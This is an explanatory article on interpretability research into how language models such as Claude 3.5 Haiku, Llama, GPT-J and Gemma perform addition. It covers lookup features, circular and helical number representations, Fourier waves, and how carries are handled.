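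In the column method, 6 + 9 gives both the 5 and the 1 to carry, but in the graph it gives only the 5. The extra ten is already included in the estimate, because the low-precision path treats the operands as whole amounts near 36 and 60, not as a 3 and a 5. Someone adding in columns also has to finish the units before the tens, whereas the model works on both at once. When asked, though, the model described the column method.

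The low-precision path looks a little like rounding 59 up to 60, but the model corrects its estimate using the last digits instead of subtracting 1. The evidence covers only sums of numbers with at most two digits. An estimate accurate to within 4 is enough for these, but for longer sums the model would need either to estimate much more precisely or to compute more digits exactly.

### The same feature in citations and longer calculations

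Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6 + 9 feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of start and end times for astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted an end time of minute 45.

The researchers examined another example in more detail, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which the next item was the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contained five features that they recognised from ordinary addition, and features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

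The model could have memorised that this volume appeared in 1995. To test this, the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as we would expect if the model was adding to get the last digit. This is good evidence that the model used addition for this one citation, but 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry, so the swap doesn't show how the model gets the tens digit.

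Naganna and colleagues found neurons that Llama models use for sums in symbols, words and code, but all their prompts asked for a calculation. In the citation, the model first has to recognise that it needs to add and work out which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how it does this.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 would normally push it towards answering 9. In this graph they still did, but with the help of features that respond to the type of expression, they also activated features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think the model may generally reuse the same basic sums, while other features determine what happens to the results. A person doing this calculation would also have to keep the 9 in mind without giving it as the answer.

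### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published successful examples that had taught them something interesting. They present these as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases, not as a measure of how common it is. They also say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

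Some of the computation is hidden in the corrections, which researchers can include in the graph but can't interpret or trace back to their source. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so for 36 + 59 the graph can show that information about the 59 reaches the equals sign, but not why the model attended to the 59. The simplified diagrams omit features that recognise the prompt as arithmetic, which the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting.

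These gaps probably matter less for short sums than for most other tasks, because the researchers could check the features against all 10,000 cases. But even if the replacement model matches the original on every output, it might compute the answers differently. The interventions reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the problem by tracing ordinary neurons instead of replacement features. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. Using the same 10,000 pairs of operands, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answer for each pair, then looked for neurons whose contributions depended on the last digit of the sum.

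A neuron's score for sums ending in 5, for example, is the probability that it contributes more to a randomly chosen sum ending in 5 than to a randomly chosen sum ending in another digit. A score of 1 means that the neuron always contributes more to the sum ending in 5, and 0.5 means that it doesn't distinguish between the two. A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the neuron then reliably contributes less to sums ending in 5.

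| Property of the sum | Best neuron for each of the ten digits (scores below 0.5 reversed) |
| --- | --- |
| Last digit | 0.94 to almost 1.00 |
| Tens digit | 0.86 to 0.97 |

The best neurons for the last digit also produced clean diagonal lines when plotted against the two operands, much like Claude's feature for sums ending in 5. The patterns for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum. We would expect this if Llama also combined an exact last digit with a rough estimate.

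They ran the same search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9, to check that their method didn't find patterns everywhere. The search found one neuron for odd sums and another for multiples of 5, but nothing comparable for the other numbers. Scores for 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to 0.5. Llama therefore doesn't appear to rely on individual neurons that track such remainders.

Automatically written descriptions of these neurons mostly missed their role in addition, much as Anthropic's researchers had misread the 6 + 9 feature. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years such as 2017 in discussions of US presidents. That description may also be accurate, since a neuron that promotes numbers ending in 7 could be useful for both addition and years.

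The search covered only properties of the sum, so it provides no evidence on whether Llama has neurons for particular digit pairs such as 6 + 9. Arora and colleagues also report no intervention for addition, unlike Nikankin and colleagues, who removed neurons from the earlier Llama 3 8B.

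## Numbers stored as points on circles, and adding by rotation

Some researchers think language models store each number as positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks, and add two numbers by adding their angles. This method is systematic, but it isn't the column method. The idea came from studying a network far too small to use language.

### A small network that adds in circles

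In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on modular addition, where sums start again from zero at a fixed number, in this case 113, as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others, as if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a move from memorising to understanding a principle. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had formed gradually before accuracy jumped, and that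 the jump came while training was removing the memorised answers.

The general method puts each number on five circles. On a given circle, the number n has the angle 360° × k × n / 113, where k is the number of times the circle goes round between 0 and 113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of starting again at 113. The network does this with two formulas from school trigonometry:

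cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Each possible answer, with angle z, then gets a score of cos(x + y − z), which is highest when z matches the sum.

A perfectly precise network would need only one circle. But if the 113 numbers go round it just once, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If the circles all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

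The evidence for this method is strong. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five key frequencies, but its performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also found both products from the cosine formula in the network's activity in almost equal amounts, as the formula requires.

Networks with a similar design can learn a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) contrasts the method above, the Clock, with one called the Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying. Changing the network's width or how strongly it used attention could sharply change which method it learned.

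### 36 + 59 on circles

A language model has to do ordinary addition, but circles can help with that too. Suppose a circle has a period of 10, meaning that the numbers go round once every ten. Each step is then 36°, and numbers with the same last digit share a point. The 36 is at 216° and the 59 is at 324°:

216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same as 180°

Five steps of 36° also make 180°, so the answer ends in 5. The trigonometric formulas give the same result:

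cos(216° + 324°) = (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1

sin(216° + 324°) = (−0.588 × 0.809) + (−0.809 × −0.588) = 0

The point with cosine −1 and sine 0 is at 180°.

In the Pizza method, the midpoint of the two points lies in the direction 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, so the answer is again 5. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other, as for 1 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Circles with other periods can handle these cases, which may be why networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

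Other periods give other information about the sum:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle of period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own point, but neighbouring points are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides. A model can therefore combine a rough position on the period-100 circle with reliable positions on the circles of shorter period. To tell 95 from 195, it also needs some record of overall size.

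Finding the last digit on a circle of period 10 is the same calculation as adding the units column mod 10. A full turn of the circle corresponds to the 1 that the column method carries to the next column. The circle of period 100 already includes this extra ten, because it starts from the full numbers 36 and 59.

### Slow waves and fast waves

A language model doesn't need circles to do ordinary addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for them in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, worded like "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7% right.

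They first checked what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, its answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seemed to start with an estimate and then refine it.

They then broke each layer's scores for the possible answers into waves. A wave is another way to describe a circle, since a point moving round a circle rises and falls in a wave. Slow waves raise the scores of all the numbers in a broad region. Fast waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise every second number, every fifth number and so on. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves together were enough to pick out 108.

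To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed the slow or the fast ones from different parts of it:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore mainly compute the answer's rough size, and the attention layers mainly compute its remainders. The MLP layers also help with remainders, since removing the fast waves from both kinds of layer did much more damage than removing them from attention alone. The model's mistakes are consistent with this division. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, it tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

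Claude 3.5 Haiku also combined an estimate with an exact last digit, and people can estimate and calculate separately too. But the split between attention and MLP layers may not apply to other models, since Nikankin and colleagues found that MLP layers did most of the arithmetic in the models they studied.

The fast waves come from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL trained only on sums, from random starting values, had no fast waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached only 54%. It reached 100% in all five attempts when the researchers gave it the number vectors that GPT-2 had learned from text and kept them fixed. So GPT-2 already stored numbers in a form that suited addition before anyone trained it specifically to add.

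Zhou and colleagues suspected that larger commercial models work the same way, because when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, they were always off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence by itself, because someone adding in columns who forgets to carry into the tens column is also off by 10.

### A helix in three language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, makes the most detailed case that general language models add by rotation. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

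They proposed that the vector for a number n depends on nine quantities: n itself, and the cosine and sine of

360° × n / T, for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number on a line, and the other eight place it on four circles. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. In their first analysis, the period of 2 appeared when they used 360 numbers but not when they used 361, though later tests showed that the model does use it.

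To check whether the models use the helix, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with one they had calculated from the nine quantities for the right number. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, at the most effective layer for each method, they found:

| What they put in | Rise in the right answer's score |
| --- | --- |
| The model's full vector for the right number | 8.34 |
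| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The best nine-part summary from a standard statistical method | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in n with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix reproduced most of the full vector's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula wasn't simply flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the vectors probably also contain information in other forms.

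In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe the calculation like this:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at that operand's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for the sum.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third step is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses the trigonometric formulas, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their other evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a model that stores every number as a helix would need to build the helix for 95 however it worked out the answer. The experiments are good evidence that these models store numbers on circles, but weaker evidence that they add by rotation.

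Llama 3.1 8B also fitted the account less well than the other two models. The helix for the operands worked, but the helix for the sum had less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods, perhaps because its MLP layers are more complex, with each neuron multiplying two values computed from its input.

GPT-J's mistakes fit a combination of an exact last digit with a less reliable estimate. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Forgetting to carry would explain the low answers but not the high ones. The researchers also found no significant evidence that the low answers came mainly from sums where the units add up to 10 or more. They think the mistakes happen when the model reads the answer off the helix, because numbers ten apart get similar scores there.

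A network may use circles because adding along a line is less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line that fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They compare the use of circles to people using decimal digits instead of a slide rule, on which a tiny error in position gives a wrong answer. On this view, the small circles do the same job as the digits in a written number.

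### The same adder for months and hours

Llama 3.1 8B stores the twelve months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that it doesn't use that circle to work out "six months after August", as it might if it added by rotation. Instead, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February, as many people would.

The researchers copied part of the model's activity between different kinds of question. Activity from 6 + 8 made the model answer February to a question about months, and activity from "six months after August" made it answer a plain sum with 14. Copying from months to sums produced the expected number more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, which the researchers counted as a success because the two numbers are the same point on a circle of period 100.

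This also showed that in 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month for a question like "twenty months after October", it had worked out the right sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into a month.

The researchers then trained probes on ordinary sums to read the circles, and used the probes to set the circles to a different total during questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and this kind of change generally worked. But they had to make the change ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

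The 28 neurons that do much of the adding in one layer fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow in a fixed direction on its group's circle, and the arrow is longer when the neuron is more active. The group's arrows add up to one that points at the sum. Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only those two made the model more likely to give a number next to the correct sum.

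### Other rotations, and a newer model

Some rotations in these networks don't move a number around a circle. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B stores the digits of a three-digit sum. From about layer 17, he could edit one digit of the answer without changing the others, such as turning 423 into 453. But an edit learned from sums with a particular hundreds digit didn't work on sums with a different hundreds digit until he rotated it.

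This rotation converts one set of directions in the network's activity into another, so it isn't evidence for or against the Clock. Yan's results do suggest that separate digits can describe the late layers of a Llama model, even if circles describe the earlier layers better.

The circles may also matter less in some newer models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, located the part of Gemma 4 12B's activity that controls its answers to two-digit sums. The most circle-like directions in that activity accounted for 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4 reads and writes one digit at a time, so it has no single token for 36 that could be placed on a circle. This might explain the difference, though comparing two models can't establish that.

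Gemma 4 seems to have the whole answer before it starts writing. Juan and colleagues swapped one answer for another with the same first digit, in a part of the model's activity that barely affects the digit being written. In 77.6% of cases, the model wrote the same first digit and then the second digit of the new answer. Baeumel and colleagues had found little trace of the units digit before the answer was written in older models that write one digit at a time, but they tested sums with three-digit answers.

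### Rules or rotation

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models add with a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they use the Clock. The two papers may partly describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron reads the circle of period 10 and responds most strongly at 180°. Its input is 1 for sums that end in 5 and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. If its threshold is 0.9, it is active only for sums that end in 5, and anyone who looked at that neuron alone would call it a heuristic about the last digit.

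| Neuron in the rules account | The same neuron in the circles account |
| --- | --- |
| Responds to sums that end in 5 | Reads one angle on the circle of period 10 |
| Responds to remainder 2 after dividing by 5 | Reads one angle on the circle of period 5 |
| Responds to even sums | Reads one side of the circle of period 2 |
| Responds to sums from 240 to 270 | Reads part of a slow wave, or of the line |

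Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit, odd sums and multiples of 5, but no comparable neurons for remainders after dividing by 3, 7 or 9. We would expect this if the neurons read from circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* are better evidence for such circles, because each one seems to follow a separate rule, but together they indicate an angle.

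The overlap is limited, as Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons Nikankin and colleagues found look unlike those in GPT-J. Even in GPT-J, replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix kept only about 75% of the performance.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue against treating heuristics and reliable procedures as rivals. They call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer at once. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day and can only read and add to the notes left on the table. No member knows the whole case, but the jury still reaches a verdict.

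The "heuristic exclusion fallacy" is the mistake of concluding that a model has no reliable way of doing a task because it relies on a heuristic that would be unreliable by itself. Heuristics that are inadequate alone can be enough together, as when "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. Similarly, a circle of period 5 can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, so the model needs another circle to tell them apart.

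This is a good objection to concluding that a model has no algorithm just because its neurons look like simple rules. It doesn't show that the rules combine reliably. Queloz and Beckmann accept that reliability is a matter of degree and holds only over some range of cases, and GPT-J's rules together give the wrong answer to almost a fifth of two-digit sums. The circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also have periods of at most 100, so longer numbers would need something more than these circles.

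Accounts still differ on how the model combines the two last digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku has lookup-table features for particular pairs, such as 6 + 9, while a rotation applies the same formula to every pair. This difference could be partly an effect of the method, because Anthropic's researchers trained their replacement model to use only a few features at a time, which might split one smooth pattern into many pieces.

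The design of the neurons also makes it harder to tell rotation from a set of rules. The trigonometric formulas require multiplication, but an ordinary neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. GPT-J would have to approximate each product with many neurons, and each of those could look like a rule. Llama's neurons can multiply. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons studied in *Arithmetic in the Wild* multiplied a reading of one number by a reading of the other, as rotation would require. For plain sums, each of the two readings mixed both numbers in all 28 neurons, so it is harder to tell what they compute.

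Two experiments could help to separate a table from a rotation:

| Experiment | If the model uses a table | If the model rotates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the neurons most active for 6 + 9 | It fails on sums like 36 + 59 but still solves 37 + 58 | It gets worse on many pairs of digits at once |
| Train a model on sums that never put a 6 and a 9 together in the units column | It fails on 36 + 59 | It solves 36 + 59 |

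The small network of Nanda and colleagues passed a test like the second one by correctly adding thousands of pairs of numbers that it had not seen in training. Researchers can't run that test on an existing language model, because its training text will have contained every pair of digits many times. They would have to train a new model on text without those sums.

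## How models handle the carry internally

Representing numbers on a circle of period 10 is enough to find that 36 + 59 ends in 5, but it loses the ten that the column method would carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add such numbers without computing a separate carry. The best evidence that a network adds in something like columns would therefore be a separate internal carry that its answer depends on.

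### Small networks trained only on addition

Researchers have found carries most clearly in very small networks trained only on arithmetic. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied one with a single layer. It computed the digits of the answer in parallel, each in its own stream, and used somewhat different methods at different positions. It did badly on rare sums in which a carry runs through several columns, as in 55555 + 44446 = 100001. A network with one layer has only one round of gathering and combining information for each digit it writes, so it can't work out one column first and then use the result in the next.

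Networks with two layers have more room. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides addition into four steps and reports that a particular part of the two-layer network performs each one, on all the columns at once. For 147 + 255 the steps look like this:

| Step | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the digits in each column | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Check which totals reach 10 | No | No | Yes |
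| Find where a carried 1 arrives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add the carried 1s and keep the last digit | 4 | 0 | 2 |

This is the arithmetic of the column method, but the network doesn't work from right to left. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because the hundreds column receives a 1 only if the tens column receives one first.

The same arrangement appeared in networks with three layers and in networks that write their answer from left to right. A network trained on 3-digit sums could add longer numbers once its training included a tiny set of longer sums. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* offers only suggestive evidence that three language models of about 7 billion parameters (Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr) work in a similar way after further training on addition.

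Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer network on 5-digit sums and sorted the training examples by the steps a pupil would need: add two digits, add two digits and a carry, or add a carry and also pass one on. The network learned the units digit much faster than the other digits, since the units digit never receives a carry. It learned to add two digits before it learned to use a carry, and its progress on passing a carry along was much more erratic. Qiu and colleagues liken this to human learning, in which people also master simpler steps before harder ones.

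That comparison is loose, because the units digit depends on two digits and the leftmost digit on all ten, so almost any learner should find the units digit easier. The researchers also took the three categories from human arithmetic, so the order in which the network improved on them doesn't show that it divides the task the way people do. Its attention patterns are better evidence, because different heads handled adding digits and using carries. Each head covered only three adjacent digits, which Qiu and colleagues think is too few for long chains of carries. A network that uses only a column and the two to its right can't determine the carry if the digits in each of those two columns add up to 9, which happens about 1% of the time with random digits.

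Extra training on the hard cases fixes most of this. Researchers have since trained 46 networks with two or three layers on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 got more than 99.99% of problems right, on numbers of up to 13 digits. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the researchers adjusted 60% of the training problems to make these chains and other rare cases more common. A pupil using the column method wouldn't need extra practice on long chains, because each step is an ordinary carry.

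The accurate networks also sort the columns first instead of working from the right. They separate those that certainly pass a carry, those that certainly don't, and those whose digits add up to 9, which pass a carry only if they receive one from the column to their right. Then they work out the uncertain ones.

In 147 + 245, the tens digits add up to 8, so the hundreds digit is 3 whatever the units digits are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the network also has to use the units digits. Because 7 + 5 = 12 carries a 1 into the tens column, the hundreds digit is 4. This procedure always gives the right answer, and it lets the network write the leftmost digit first.

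These are also the networks in which switching the deciding carry changed exactly the digit it should. Finding what to switch was hard. In a 6-digit network that could also subtract, three attention heads delivered the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Swapping one head's activity did almost nothing, but swapping all three changed the digit every time. The networks have only about 10 million parameters, and their builders don't claim that large language models work the same way.

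### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues think that general language models use the first part of this procedure without the second. On their account, a model that writes one digit at a time looks at the next column to the right, and guesses if that column doesn't settle the matter. To write the hundreds digit, it needs the carry out of the tens column. If t is the total of the tens digits and c_max is the largest carry that could come into the tens column, the model chooses with equal chance between

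floor(t / 10) and floor((t + c_max) / 10)

With two operands, c_max is 1. For 147 + 245, t is 8, so both expressions give 0 and the model correctly starts its answer with 3. For 147 + 255, t is 9, so one expression gives 0 and the other gives 1, and the model starts its answer with 3 or 4 at random.

They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with five sets of 100 sums:

| Kind of sum | Example | Tens digits add up to | First digit |
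| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | Usually right |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | Usually right |
| Carry from the tens only | 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | Usually right |
| Carry from the units runs through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Often wrong |
| No carry, but the tens make 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | Often wrong |

The last row is the most informative. A person adding 256 and 142 in columns has nothing to carry and should find it as easy as 231 + 124, but the models had trouble with it. The number of carries therefore can't be what makes a sum hard for them. The last two rows also show that the models don't simply assume there is no carry when they are unsure, because they would then always get 256 + 142 right.

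Baeumel and colleagues also calculated how accurate the first digit should be overall. The tens digits can have 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 forces a guess, which gives

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

The measured accuracy was close to this. Gemma got 97.1% of first digits right with no worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%.

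But the 19 totals aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9 (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on), and only one pair adds up to 0. For random digits, the rule therefore predicts

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

Always guessing "no carry" would do only slightly better, because the units column produces a carry a bit less than half the time. Gemma did better than either, so it probably got some information from the units digits. That agrees with the earlier probes, which recovered the units digit somewhat more often than chance. The rule seems right about which sums are hard, but it is probably too strict in assuming that the model uses nothing beyond the next column.

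### More than two operands

The rule makes a stronger prediction about longer lists of numbers, since larger carries leave more totals undecided. Take 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901. The tens digits add up to 28, and with four operands the units column could pass on anything from 0 to 3. The tens column then comes to somewhere between 28 and 31, so it passes on either a 2 or a 3. (The units add up to 21, so the right carry is 3.)

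For random digits, every last digit of a column total is equally likely, which makes the prediction easy to work out:

| Operands | Largest carry | Totals that leave the carry undecided | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | Those ending in 9 | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | Those ending in 8 or 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | Those ending in 7, 8 or 9 | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | All except those ending in 0 | 55% |

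Baeumel and colleagues tested the models on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each number of operands. Accuracy on whole sums fell steeply as the number of operands increased. They report that first-digit accuracy in Mistral and Gemma closely followed their version of this prediction.

People also find long lists of numbers harder to add. With the column method, though, they already know the carry when they start on the tens, because they have finished adding the units. The extra work comes from adding longer columns and remembering larger carries.

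Baeumel and colleagues report that every pretrained model they investigated could look only one digit ahead, whatever its tokenizer. Llama-3 8B is harder to describe this way because it writes three digits at once. The models they tested are also fairly old. More recent work by Juan and colleagues suggests that Gemma 4 12B has both digits of a two-digit answer ready before it writes the first.

### The carry as an estimated amount

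Wen and colleagues explain the mistakes of Qwen3-4B by a noisy estimate of what the columns to the right add up to. They call the true amount the carry potential. If r_1 is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r_2 the total in the column after that, and so on, then

carry potential = r_1 / 10 + r_2 / 100 + r_3 / 1000 + …

The carry is the whole-number part of the potential. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 245, the potential is 8/10 + 12/100 = 0.92, so there is no carry. For 147 + 255, it is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. Noise can push 1.02 below 1 more easily than it can push 0.92 above 1.

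With the amount of noise they found in Qwen3-4B, the two accounts give these chances of a wrong first digit:

| Sum | Carry potential | Looking one column ahead | Noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 + 245 = 392 | 0.92 | 0% | About 5% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 1.02 | 50% | About 34% |

Averaged over all sums of two 3-digit numbers, a noisy estimate of this kind would get about 96% of first digits right. This figure is only rough, as before, and it is too close to the 95% from looking one column ahead for overall accuracy to distinguish the two methods.

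Sums whose tens digits add up to 9 could distinguish the one-column rule from a noisy estimate. A model using the one-column rule ignores the units, so it should do equally badly on all of these sums. If the model makes a noisy estimate, the units should matter a lot. It would get 145 + 255, which has a potential of exactly 1.00, wrong half the time, and 149 + 259, which has a potential of 1.08, wrong about 5% of the time. The one-column rule is the formula behind the estimate cut off after its first term, so a model could also fall between the two.

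Most of the evidence from inside Qwen3-4B comes from its last layer, as it writes a digit in the middle of the answer. Wen and colleagues mapped the network's activity in two dimensions and found ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write. Within each cluster, the points separated by carry, so a 3 from a column total of 3 with no carry lay apart from a 3 from a total of 2 with a carry of 1. Most of the model's mistakes lay in the gaps between clusters.

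The carry potential rose smoothly along a line of points with the same column total. A column with a total of 1 gives the digit 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether the carry is 0, 1 or 2, and the line for that total ran through the clusters for all three digits. When the model was wrong, its answer was usually the next digit along such a line, as we would expect if it had the right column total but the wrong carry.

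Two further tests support this. In the first, they trained one probe to read the last digit of the column total and another to read the potential, then added the two readings to get a digit. They replaced each reading in turn with the true value:

| Column total | Carry | Correct digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read by the probe | True value | 96.0% |
| True value | Read by the probe | 90.5% |
| Read by the probe | Read by the probe | 86.7% |

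The model itself got 86.3% of digits right, so its information about the column totals is good and its information about the carry is worse. A person adding many long numbers on paper might well find the carry easier than the column total, because the carry from the previous column is fresh in mind or written at the top, while adding the column is laborious.

Wen and colleagues then used the probes to correct the model as it wrote, overwriting each digit that didn't fit the column total plus any plausible carry. This raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% and rarely spoiled a correct digit. Asking the model to try again had corrected almost none of its mistakes. This is decent evidence that the right information is often still present when the model writes a wrong digit. However, the probes did the final addition in these cases, so the result doesn't show how the model adds.

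In the second test, they pushed the last layer's activity from the average state for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the average state for "5, with a carry of 2", and in the reverse direction. For digits the model had got wrong, which lay near the border, a small push was enough to change the answer. Digits it had got right needed a larger push. This fits a smooth scale with a threshold, but the last layer's activity determines the next token almost directly, so pushing it from the average state for 4 to the average state for 5 should produce a 5 whatever method the model used.

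They acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that computes the carry, and that they studied only models that write single digits. They conjecture that the noise comes partly from attention spread over a long text.

If they are right, the model adds the digits in each column separately, as in the column method, but determines the carry from the approximate size of the part of the sum to the right. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead estimates the whole sum.

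### Carries that a probe can read

Several researchers have read carries from the activity of language models with probes. The most detailed account is in *Addition in Four Movements*, where Yao Yan studied Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model that got 97% of sums with one to six digits right. The probes read the position just before the answer, layer by layer, and the results suggested four stages:

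| Stage | What became readable | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising the problem | Whether the larger number comes first, comes second or equals the other | By about 14 |
| Calculating | The carry from each column, and the sum | 14 to 19 |
| Separating the digits | Each digit of the sum | After about 25 |
| Preparing the output | The correct answer as the most likely next token | 23 to 31 |

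The model seems to read the problem, calculate with carries and then write the digits, as in a worked sum. Yan takes this as evidence that the model computes answers instead of recalling them, but not that it follows the procedure people use.

The timing of the second stage doesn't fit the column method very well. Carries from the units, tens and hundreds all became readable at nearly the same depth, with close to 100% accuracy by layer 19, whereas someone working from the right would know the units carry first. The probe for the sum also reached nearly 100% at about layer 19, so there is no sign that the model had the carries before the answer. We would see this timing if the model resolved all the columns at once, as the small networks do, or if the carries were a by-product of the answer.

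A carry is very easy to recover from a finished sum, because the units digits produce a carry exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than both of them. In 36 + 59 = 95, for example, 5 is smaller than 6 and 9. A network that stored the operands and reached 95 without computing a carry would therefore still contain all the information a probe needs to detect one.

*Modular Arithmetic* describes separate groups of neurons for each digit in Llama 3 8B, but its main experiments used sums without carries, so this finding doesn't settle how the model handles the carry.

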